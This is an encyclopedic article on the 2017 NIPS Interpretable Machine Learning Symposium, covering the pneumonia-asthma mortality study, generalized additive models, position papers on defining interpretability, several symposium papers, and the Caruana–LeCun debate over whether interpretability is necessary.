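# The NIPS 2017 Interpretable Machine Learning Symposium and its debate on whether interpretability is necessary

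## Black-box models and the pneumonia study, 1990s to 2015

The Interpretable Machine Learning Symposium took place on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large annual machine learning conference. People remember it mostly for a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability, meaning that people can follow how a model reaches its predictions. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Kilian Weinberger argued that it does not. In the debate, as in earlier talks, Caruana relied on a pneumonia study from the 1990s in which the most accurate model might have sent home patients who needed hospital care.

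A machine learning model turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into a prediction, such as the chance of death. A training program, rather than a person, sets the rule for doing this by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past cases with known outcomes. In a held-out test, researchers measure the model's accuracy on other cases from the same source, set aside beforehand, to check that it has picked up more than the quirks of the training cases. A common score is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who died) above a random negative one; guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A prospective trial takes much more work because doctors use the model on new patients and researchers measure what happens to them, ideally against a randomized control group.

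A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is designed so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. Caruana, who uses the word "intelligible", wrote in the abstract of the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* that deep neural networks, boosted trees and random forests (the last two combine many decision trees) are usually not very intelligible, while logistic regression, small trees and short lists of rules are intelligible but usually less accurate. One can also keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its predictions that a separate method produces after training. In the tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) gave the example of training a simple "mimic" model to copy a complicated one, and warned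 that the copy may not match what the original does.

### Eight ways to predict death from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment cost a small fraction of a hospital stay, and hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems. The researchers planned to predict each patient's chance of dying so that doctors could admit those at high risk and send the rest home with antibiotics.

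*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 findings from the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. About 11% of the patients had died. The team trained the models on 9,847 cases and held out the other 4,352 for testing.

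One of the eight was a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connection strengths are adjusted during training. Another was a rule learner, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). A first program searched the training cases for rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". A second program picked the subset of rules whose mistakes carried the lowest penalty, with a heavier penalty for classifying a patient who later died as low-risk. When rules conflicted, the system chose the prediction whose rules had the larger total strength. It classified patients whom no rule covered as high-risk.

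Apart from the asthma problem, overall accuracy was the wrong measure for this task because the doctors wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low-risk to survive. The rule set that met this target put 35% of the test patients in the low-risk group and classified only 45% of all patients correctly, because it labelled so many survivors high-risk.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that the best neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 of AUC on these data, and by 0.86 to 0.77 on a second pneumonia data set. These were multitask networks, a design that Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell had presented in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*. Such networks are also trained to predict things that are unknown at admission, such as the length of the hospital stay, which can help them recognize severe illness.

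The 1997 comparison used a plain network and found much smaller differences between the methods. All eight error rates lay within one percentage point of each other, and Cooper and colleagues calculated that distinguishing logistic regression from another method would take, on average, about 450,000 cases. Logistic regression's 0.77 on the second data set also looks unusually low. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, got 0.828 from it with 1,200 training cases but 0.774 with 1,601, and suspected that their way of selecting variables was the cause. The multitask network predicted best on the same test, but its 0.863 was not significantly different from the 0.851 of a set of 35 readable rules, so choosing a readable model did not mean giving up much predictive performance.

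### The asthma rule

The rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team asked the doctors about the rule, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing, so they notice trouble and seek care sooner. Doctors consider them high-risk and admit them at once, often straight into intensive care. This early, intensive care is so effective that asthmatics with pneumonia die less often than other pneumonia patients.

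The rule does not appear in the 1995 or 1997 paper, so the story depends on Caruana's later accounts. The pattern itself is better supported, because it appeared again in the 2015 reanalysis of the 14,199 patients' records.

Every one of those patients was in a hospital, but the researchers wanted to know who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues knew about this gap and wrote that they were assuming that a patient with a very low chance of dying in the hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This is false for asthmatics, because hospital care is the reason their death rate is low. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have given the ideal data, but the team ruled this out as unethical because some very sick people would have been sent home. They proposed instead randomizing which doctors saw the model's advice.

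In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 pneumonia patients come to a group of hospitals, and 1,000 of them have asthma.

| Group (invented numbers) | Death rate | In the records? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 asthmatics, given intensive care | 5% | yes |
| 9,000 other patients, given ordinary care | 11% | yes |
| The same asthmatics, if sent home | 20% | no |

Suppose two crude models use only asthma to predict a patient's risk of death. Both give patients without asthma an 11% risk, but Model A gives asthmatics 5% and Model B gives them 20%. Model B is better for deciding whom to admit, but Model A scores better on held-out data. Patients without asthma account for 990 of the 1,040 recorded deaths, so ranking asthmatics as safer is right more often than wrong. Model A's AUC is about 0.53, while Model B's is about 0.47, which is worse than guessing. Model A's percentages also match the recorded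 death rates exactly, while Model B's figure for asthmatics is four times the recorded rate.

Anyone choosing by test score would therefore choose A. If the hospitals then sent home every patient with a predicted risk below 8%, all 1,000 asthmatics would go home, and 200 would die instead of 50. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those records would also contain no asthmatics who had been sent home. Caruana, Teredesai and Ghassemi (2020), in the session *Frontiers in Machine Learning*, pointed out that a model might similarly find high blood pressure good for patients, because the people who have it are treated for it.

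### Why the team set the network aside

Because the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the researchers inferred that the more accurate network must have found it too. Nobody could check this by inspecting the network. Cooper and colleagues had already listed the difficulty of inspecting what neural networks have learned, or adding medical knowledge to them, as a weakness.

The team would not have rejected the network because of asthma alone. Caruana and colleagues list several possible repairs, including retraining without the asthmatic patients or without the asthma input. But the team worried about patterns that no rule had revealed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known to fix it. The team instead used logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight.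 It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing the asthma weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, tried to estimate how much money that caution might have cost. The second data set covered patients treated at home as well as in the hospital, and "dire outcomes" included death, severe complications and certain intensive care admissions. Of 686 test patients, the network marked 394 as fit for home treatment, and five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, also with five dire outcomes (1.8%). Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network in emergency departments across the United States might save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars.

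But 132 of the 394 had been in the hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done just as well at home. The same assumption fails for asthmatics, though it is safer here because the cut-off selected only patients at very low risk. The paper calls the estimate preliminary and says that only experiments could settle the question. It also cites a controlled trial of a different mortality model, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which showing clinicians the model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

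### Generalized additive models and the 2015 reanalysis

Two decades later Caruana, by then at Microsoft Research, went back to the 14,199 records with a kind of model meant to be both accurate and readable. A generalized additive model (GAM) sums one learned curve per input:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

$x_j$ is the value of the $j$th input, $f_j$ is the curve for that input, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, here the probability $p$ of death. The link function $g$ converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ is the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

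Some inputs matter in combination, and a sum of separate curves misses this. The extension with pairwise terms, GA2M, adds a learned surface for selected pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A surface of this kind can be printed on a page as a heat map. The training program first builds the best GAM it can, then looks for pairs of features that explain the GAM's remaining errors. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model consists of 46 curves and 10 heat maps. The heat map for age and cancer shows that the youngest patients are at the highest risk among those with cancer, while risk rises with age among those without it.

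The height of each curve at a patient's value on the horizontal axis is the number of points that input adds to the patient's risk score. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches about +0.35 at 86. If the baseline risk is one in ten and every other input contributes nothing, a 40-year-old has roughly an 8% chance of dying and an 86-year-old roughly 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which more than doubles the odds of dying.

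The curves also reveal oddities in the data. The heart rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients recorded in that range. The database stored all normal and missing values as zero.

Caruana and colleagues tested the models on the original split of the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which of some 100,000 hospital patients would be back within 30 days, from 3,956 inputs each. These are the AUCs:

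| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

This comparison does not include a neural network, but adding the reported lead of about 0.02 to logistic regression's score puts the old networks near 0.86, level with GA2M or slightly above it. On these two tasks, at least, a black box offered almost no gain in accuracy. Both tasks use tables of named medical measurements, though, and the result does not automatically carry over to images or speech, where a single input, such as one pixel, means nothing on its own. A model with thousands of terms is also hard to read in full, so for the readmission model the researchers showed only the terms that contributed most to a given patient's risk.

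As expected, the GA2M had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. It had learned the same about a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. In talks in 2017, Caruana named chest pain and heart disease instead. The suspected cause is the same as for asthma, namely that these patients are already in contact with doctors, come in sooner and get more aggressive care. The 2015 paper calls for further investigation before anyone edits the curves for chest pain and lung disease.

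### Editing the curve, keeping the variable

A model that is a sum of curves is easy to edit because changing one curve leaves the others unchanged. The training program centers each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so someone can flatten the asthma curve to zero without shifting the average prediction. They can also redraw it so that asthma raises the risk score. The curve's new height has to come from medical judgment, because the records include no asthmatics who were sent home. As the invented example suggests, the edited model may well score lower on the held-out test than the original.

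By 2017 Caruana was warning against deleting asthma from the data before training, which the 2015 paper had listed as a possible repair for a neural network. The slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) include the lesson "Must keep potentially offending features in model!" When an input is removed and the model is retrained, the curves of correlated inputs change. Wheezing, for instance, is among the 46 inputs, and asthmatics wheeze. Without an asthma column, a new model could attribute part of the effect of intensive care to wheezing, where no doctor would think to look for it. If asthma stays in during training, its own curve can absorb most of the effect, and an expert can then correct that curve.

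For the same reason, no single correction is right for every user. An insurer that sets prices and reserves wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. Asthmatics get fast, aggressive care, so the unedited curve is correct for the insurer, and editing it would make the forecasts worse. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care. In Caruana's view, data and models are right or wrong only for a particular use, and someone has to see what a model has learned to judge whether it suits that use.

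## The symposium: origins, organizers, talks and papers, 2016 to December 2017

When Caruana and colleagues published the pneumonia reanalysis in 2015, many researchers were already working on interpretability but had not agreed on a definition. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found more than 20,000 related publications on Google Scholar from the previous five years. These researchers met at several workshops in 2016 and 2017, and two position papers from those years addressed what interpretability meant.

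### The workshops of 2016 and 2017

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning in New York in 2016 and again in Sydney on 10 August 2017. *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) lists nine papers from Sydney, including ones on attributing tree ensembles' predictions to their inputs and on the motives for transparency. The Sydney organizers assumed that interpretability was needed. Their announcement, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, says that the black-box nature of accurate models "offers little comfort to decision makers" and calls it imperative to develop interpretable models that also predict well.

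Andrew Gordon Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands ran a one-day workshop at NIPS in December 2016. They wanted to learn about the world from models at least as much as they wanted to check models for errors. NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems* gives the example of a model that predicts crime. If people can see that its predictions depend on how clusters of crimes are laid out, they learn something about crime that could improve public policy.

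Nuit Blanche's *#NIPS2016* (2016), a blog post, collects the abstracts of the workshop's papers, many of which concern post-hoc explanation. One describes Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that mattered most to a neural network's choice of label. Another proposes explaining single predictions with if-then rules. It defines a model as interpretable if people can predict what it will do, and measures how often they think they can, how often they are right when they think so, and how much effort it takes them.

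### Lipton's complaint about the word

At the New York workshop, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized papers for calling models interpretable without defining the word or explaining why the property was desirable. Lipton argued that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined.

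According to Lipton, people ask for interpretability when a test score leaves out something they care about. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to be ethical and legal as well as productive, but nobody has a formula for ethics that a training program could optimize. Lipton also cites the pneumonia model and its misleading asthma pattern.

Lipton found five reasons for wanting interpretability in the papers he read: trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model would work in new conditions, useful information and fairness. He criticized the appeal to trust, arguing that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted already and interpretability adds nothing. Accuracy on a test is not enough for trust when the test differs from the real task. For example, a police force might trust a crime model's forecasts and still worry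 that the model repeats racial bias in the arrest records.

Lipton then separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation. Transparency itself has three meanings, and a model can have one kind without the others:

| Kind of transparency | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | Very large linear models, deep decision trees |
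| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning | Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training procedure, and can for example prove that it reaches a unique solution | Deep neural networks |

Decomposability is close to what Caruana calls intelligibility. The pneumonia GA2M is decomposable, and a doctor with enough patience could also simulate it, but nobody could simulate the much larger readmission model.

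Even a decomposable model can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Caruana's warning against deleting the asthma column is based on the same problem.

Post-hoc explanations include verbal accounts, pictures, lists of similar cases and simple models that imitate the black box near a single case. They let people keep using the more accurate black box. But someone who tunes explanations to please their audience may produce plausible but false ones. Lipton compared this to college admissions officers who credit "leadership" for decisions that reflect racial or gender discrimination.

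Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks. Which is more interpretable depends on the meaning chosen, and a compact network can be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules. Lipton also warned against giving up predictive power just to win over doctors, because this could hinder better health care. The paper reports no experiments. It shows that authors were using one word for several properties, but leaves open how much any of those properties helps in practice.

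### Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This definition does not specify what people find understandable, which they wanted researchers to determine by experiment. They thought too much of the existing work relied on "you'll know it when you see it".

They did not think every system needs interpretability. Explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when the problem is so well studied and the system so thoroughly tested in real use that people trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, the last of which shows that high stakes alone do not make explanations necessary.

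According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that the people who set up the problem left out something that matters. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which is measurable. For example, engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and take that into account. The pneumonia records were incomplete in this sense because they lacked asthmatics treated at home.

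Incompleteness takes several forms. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender may want a fair model without being able to write down all that fairness requires. A clinical system might optimize cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drug. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, and people have to settle these conflicts case by case. Scientists who want knowledge from a model cannot write "knowledge" as a formula. In all these cases, an explanation may let people notice what the formal problem leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one way of doing this, so there may be others.

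They sorted the ways of testing an explanation into three levels:

- In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and researchers would check whether they catch more errors. Explanations written by people serve as an important baseline.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.
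- A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers use a stand-in such as the number of inputs or the depth of a tree. This works best once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, but it may also suit methods that are still immature and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

The strength of a claim should match the level of the test. In the 2015 pneumonia study, Caruana and colleagues showed that an expert could find serious problems in the curves. By this standard, the study left open the important question of whether doctors who saw the curves made better admission decisions, which it did not measure.

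Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a large table comparing methods across real tasks, with each cell recording how well a method helped people do a task. Patterns in the table might show which features of a task matter, such as whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. They admitted that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

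### Organizers and call for papers

The symposium's proceedings list Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Rich Caruana and Herlands as organizers. Neither the proceedings nor the NeurIPS listings for the panel, debate and invited talks name Kim, though people often do. The confusion is understandable, because Kim had organized the 2016 workshop with Wilson and Herlands, and in 2017 co-edited the Sydney proceedings and gave an ICML tutorial with Doshi-Velez that was also called "Interpretable Machine Learning".

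NeurIPS's page for the symposium repeats the crime example from 2016 almost word for word. It also raises safety, saying that black-box models "will not suffice" for self-driving cars because people need ways to understand the cars' rare but serious mistakes.

The organizers asked for papers of two to four pages by 20 October on methods that are interpretable from the start, methods that give insight into existing models, or "perspectives either for or against interpretability in general". That last option set the symposium apart from the Sydney workshop. The organizers were hardly neutral, since Caruana and Simard later argued one side of the debate. None of the 25 titles in the proceedings indicates a case against interpretability, so the guests had to make that case.

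### The programme

The symposium began at 2 pm on 7 December, and the last start time on the schedule is 8 pm. The schedule that survives on the NeurIPS site gives times without session titles, so the order of events is uncertain. Separate listings identify several sessions.

The two invited speakers on record are Bernhard Schölkopf, known for work on kernel methods and causality, and Jerry Zhu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NeurIPS's listings, *Bernard Scholkopf* (2017) and *Jerry Zhu (UW-Madison)* (2017), give no topic for either talk. Schölkopf had also been on the Sydney workshop's panel with Tony Jebara, Kim and Kush Varshney, according to ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017).

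Caruana moderated a panel with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou and Lipton (NeurIPS panel listing, 2017). Wallach studied machine learning and society, Wagstaff used machine learning in planetary science at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Saria worked on medical prediction, and Zhou had developed ways to see what the units in an image network respond to.

The organizers planned for speakers in the debate to argue each side of topics chosen in advance, with questions after each argument. NeurIPS's official listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), omits Weinberger, so anyone relying on it alone would think LeCun faced two opponents by himself.

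The symposium also included a session introducing a competition, the Explainability in Machine Learning Challenge (NeurIPS, *Explainability challenge introduced*, 2017). According to the symposium page, the challenge would create new benchmarks to encourage work on interpretable learning algorithms.

NIPS 2017 had other meetings on interpretability. *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (NeurIPS, 2017) announced a workshop, subtitled "Now what?", on the practical use of explanation methods for neural networks. The workshop's organizers conceded that researchers still had to show that the methods were useful in practice. At a workshop on safety-critical uses of machine learning, Doshi-Velez's talk *The Role of Explanation in Holding AIs Accountable* (2017) covered explanation in health care and under the law.

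### The papers

By a rough sort, 12 of the 25 papers are about explaining models or looking inside them, and most of these deal with neural networks. They include visual explanations of image classifiers, a study of networks that model the retina, and a method, based on the mathematics of voting power, for scoring inputs. Another seven propose or analyze models with a simpler or more readable structure, including short formulas found by symbolic regression and a pared-down network for sequences. Three discuss what interpretability is or how to judge it. The other three are a statistical test for topic models, a paper on tracing where automatically generated software tests come from, and a method for handing hard cases to people.

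#### Auditing a secret score

"Distill-and-Compare", by Sarah Tan, Caruana, Giles Hooker and Yin Lou, describes a way to audit risk scores whose owners keep the model secret. The auditor needs only past cases labeled with each person's score and later outcome. The auditor trains two readable models on the same inputs, one to imitate the secret score and the other to predict the actual outcome. Both are additive models with pairwise terms, the kind Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia, so the auditor can put the scores and outcomes on a common scale and compare the two models curve by curve.

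Suppose that living in a certain district adds 0.5 to the log odds of default in the model that imitates a lender's score, but only 0.1 in the model of actual defaults. The score then implies that residents' odds of default are about 65% higher than other people's, while the repayment records imply about 11%. The method also gives confidence intervals for such gaps, which help the auditor tell a real difference from noise.

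The team applied the method to four public data sets: Lending Club loans, New York police stops, a Chicago police list of people at risk of involvement in shootings, and COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They also devised a statistical test for whether an auditor's data lack inputs that the secret model used. The COMPAS data, which the news organization ProPublica had collected, probably lack at least one such input, so an auditor using them could blame or clear the wrong input.

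The comparison can only show where a score departs from recorded outcomes. If an auditor had imitated the pneumonia network in this way, both readable models would probably have shown asthma as protective, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. A doctor reading either curve could still have noticed it.

#### Learning when to hand over a case

In "Predict Responsibly", David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel start from the fact that a model often shares its work with a person, such as a doctor or a judge. An older approach, called rejection learning, lets a model pass on a case at a fixed cost. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replace that fixed cost with the mistakes the person is likely to make. Apart from optional extra terms, their training program minimizes

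$$\sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, d_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome of case $i$, $m_i$ is the model's prediction and $d_i$ is the person's decision. The penalty for a mistake is $\ell$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it stays with the model.

In an invented example of the difference, a hospital has 100 routine cases, on which the model is wrong 20% of the time and a hurried doctor 30%, and 100 rare cases, on which the model is wrong 12% of the time and the doctor 2%. If the model hands over cases whenever its error rate is above a fixed threshold of 15%, the doctor gets the routine cases, the model keeps the rare ones, and the hospital makes 42 mistakes. A model that has learned to defer keeps the routine cases and hands over the rare ones, and the hospital makes 22 mistakes.

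Training can also penalize differences between groups in the error rates of the final decisions, whether the model or the person makes them. This favors a model that keeps cases on which the person tends to be biased. In experiments on COMPAS and health data, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. The decision-makers were simulated, however, and real doctors or judges might behave differently if they knew a machine was sending them its hard cases.

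The method can work without anyone understanding the model. It offers a different kind of protection than readable curves do, and it depends on good records of how people decide.

#### Explanations that people like

Bernease Herman's "The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability" questions the kind of human testing that Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which aim to represent the model faithfully, from persuasive ones, which also suit the audience's preferences and habits of thought. If researchers choose explanations by how well people respond to them, they may unknowingly favor persuasive ones and build people's biases into explanations meant to make the model transparent.

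Herman proposes separating the task of describing a model from the task of adapting that description to its audience, so that researchers can control how much accuracy they trade for ease of understanding. Herman's position paper has no experiment showing how often the drift happens. The danger is greater when a test asks people which explanation they prefer than when it asks them to predict the model's next output, because prediction gives them less reason to favor a pleasing but false account. Herman later added a note to the paper expressing dissatisfaction with its writing and presentation and a hope of extending it in 2020.

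#### What won't the doctor accept?

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) takes its title from an imaginary researcher's claim that doctors will not accept a neural network's cancer diagnosis without knowing the reason for it. Lipton thought this claim a poor foundation for a research field, because few of the people who repeat it have asked doctors what they want. Some demands may also be impossible for any explanation method to meet. For example, if borrowers insist that whoever decides on their loans must understand what a loan is, no explanation of how a prediction model works will satisfy them.

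Lipton also thought that people blamed neural networks for faults that all such prediction models share. A linear model also cannot distinguish causes from coincidences, and it does not account for fairness. The pneumonia study supports this, since logistic regression learned the asthma pattern too, although the team could see the faulty weight in that model and correct it.

The paper is just as critical of people who dismiss interpretability on the grounds that we trust humans even though they cannot explain their own decisions. Lipton replied that every speaker at the conference could say why they had submitted a paper and how they expected that to lead to a trip to California. Such explanations may be incomplete or even dishonest, but people who doubt them rarely stop asking others for reasons. A linear model is simple but cannot explain what real-world facts its predictions depend on,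 whereas people are complex but can explain their decisions, at least in part. Lipton wanted researchers to stop using the general word "interpretability", decide which of these properties a particular use requires, and include the doctors, lenders and others concerned in that decision.

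## The debate: is interpretability necessary for machine learning?

Caruana and Simard, both of Microsoft Research, argued for the motion that interpretability is necessary for machine learning. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and taught at New York University, and Weinberger, who taught machine learning at Cornell, argued against it.

Two sources name all four speakers, including Weinberger. *NIPS 2017*, a list of conference talks and slides by the GitHub user hindupuravinash (2017), also links to a video of the debate. *Recurrent Highway Hypernetworks, New Multimodal Environments, LDA2vec, DL for Structured Data*, an issue of the newsletter NLP News, mentions that the journalist Dave Gershgorn documented the debate, probably in the Twitter thread that the statistician Dan Simpson criticized in a blog post a few weeks later.

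Nobody seems to have published a transcript of the debate. The most detailed written account of the arguments is a one-paragraph reader comment on Simpson's post. The reader, who had apparently watched the recording, wrote "now I know what LeCun said". The description of the two main arguments below relies largely on that comment, with gaps filled from the speakers' other work where noted.

### Caruana: some faults do not show in a test

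According to this reader, Caruana's main point was that faults in testing come to light only if people can interpret the results, and the example was pneumonia and asthma. Caruana had made the same case at greater length in a talk that February, which supplies the missing steps:

1. Researchers usually judge a model by a held-out test, and the test cases come from the same source as the training cases.
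2. If the source is misleading for the intended use, a model that has learned the misleading pattern still scores well.
3. Someone who knows the field and can read the model may notice the pattern.
4. For some patterns, no other check would reveal the problem before the model did harm.
5. So where mistakes are dangerous, people need to be able to read the model.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives similar evidence from image recognition, including a model that recognized horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. The test pictures had the tag too, so the test score didn't reveal the problem. But the researchers discovered this by using a post-hoc explanation method, which highlighted the parts of each picture that the model relied on. So even if people need to look inside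 a model, the model need not be designed to be interpretable.

The fourth step is much more doubtful. The pneumonia team learned about asthma by reading a different model, but they could have learned it without any model, from a table of death rates by medical history. Caruana said in the February talk that the problem was in the data, not the machine learning. But tables become less practical as the number of inputs grows, because a misleading pattern may involve several inputs at once and nobody can tabulate every combination.

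David Bau made a broader argument against relying on tests in *In Code We Trust?* (2017), a blog post from later that month that does not mention the debate. An input of only 1,000 bits has $2^{1000}$ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The pneumonia data were also too sparse to cover the possible inputs. If each of the 46 findings were yes or no, there would be about 70 trillion possible combinations, and the team had data on 14,199 patients.

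Taken alone, Bau's first point would also rule out every drug, since drug trials rely on samples and can't cover every possible patient. The second point is stronger. A sample describes future cases only if the world stays the same, and people keep changing it. For example, once a hospital starts sending patients home on a model's advice, it no longer operates under the conditions in which it collected the model's training data.

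### LeCun: medicine relies on trials

LeCun's main point, by the same reader's account, was that testing is what matters in the end. He compared models to drugs, which researchers test in stages, starting with animals. They stop a trial if too many patients die or if the drug works so well that continuing is unnecessary. He also said that people used aspirin before 1970 without knowing how it worked. On the asthma problem, he conceded only that testing requires care.

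Set out in the same way, the argument is:

1. What matters about a model is how well it works in use.
2. A careful test under realistic conditions measures this directly.
3. Testing in stages, with rules for stopping, keeps the harm from a bad model small.
4. Medicine already accepts treatments on this basis when nobody knows how they work.
5. So machine learning needs good tests, and interpretability is not necessary.

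Many drugs fit the fourth step. *Data over dialogue* (2025) cites the philosopher Alex John London, who adds lithium, which doctors have prescribed as a mood stabilizer for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Other writers add penicillin and acetaminophen. London concludes that medical AI should favor accuracy where it conflicts with interpretability.

Aspirin is an awkward example for LeCun, however, because it went on sale in 1899, decades before randomized trials became normal in medicine. Its history shows that doctors will use a drug they do not understand, but they did not trust it because of staged trials.

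Trials have an advantage over ordinary experience because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start. *Is Machine Learning Unsafe and Irresponsible in Social Sciences?* (2023) explains that this is why a trial can give good evidence about a treatment that is itself a black box. If one group then does much worse, the treatment is the likely cause. The patients in the pneumonia records were not randomly assigned, because doctors had chosen who got intensive care.

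The AI researcher Kyunghyun Cho later gave a more qualified version of LeCun's analogy in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). Cho thinks interpretability may not be necessary for building and deploying systems, just as randomized trials can show that a drug works without anyone knowing the mechanism. But knowing the mechanism makes it easier to guess which patients a drug will help, so trials take less effort and bring fewer surprises. On this view, interpretability is optional but may save a good deal of money and prevent harm.

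### Simpson's criticism

Simpson had seen only the Twitter thread and believed that nobody had recorded the debate. He took a screenshot of LeCun's remark on clinical trials and called it "provably false" and damaging. He thought anyone who had taken an introductory course in statistical design would know better. In the comments, Simpson appears to have replied that describing trials as trying things and hoping not too many people die ignores how researchers design and run them.

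The reader who summarized the debate replied that Twitter was dangerous, because LeCun had in fact talked about stages and about stopping trials early. Another commenter posted a link to a recording. A commenter, apparently Simpson again, conceded in a further reply that working from a pull quote was part of the problem but kept the main complaint: "Neither design nor ethics has been noticeably present in predictive AI."

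LeCun's argument was stronger than the thread suggested, because he had included the qualifications a statistician would want and Simpson missed them. The remaining complaint still weakens the analogy. Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug, while machine learning researchers in 2017 mostly reported held-out tests and seldom did the kind of testing LeCun was defending.

Simpson was also angry that all four debaters were men. He wrote that they were not the only four people with distinct views on the subject, and that an all-female panel could have had an equally interesting debate. He admitted that he had just found himself in an all-male session at an upcoming statistics conference. One of that session's organizers replied that they had invited as many women as men. Simpson's complaint applies more to the debate than to the whole symposium, since three of the five members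 of the panel Caruana moderated were women, according to NeurIPS's listing.

### Simard and Weinberger

None of the written accounts reports what Simard or Weinberger argued. Their other work from the time gives some idea of their interests, but it doesn't show what they said in the debate.

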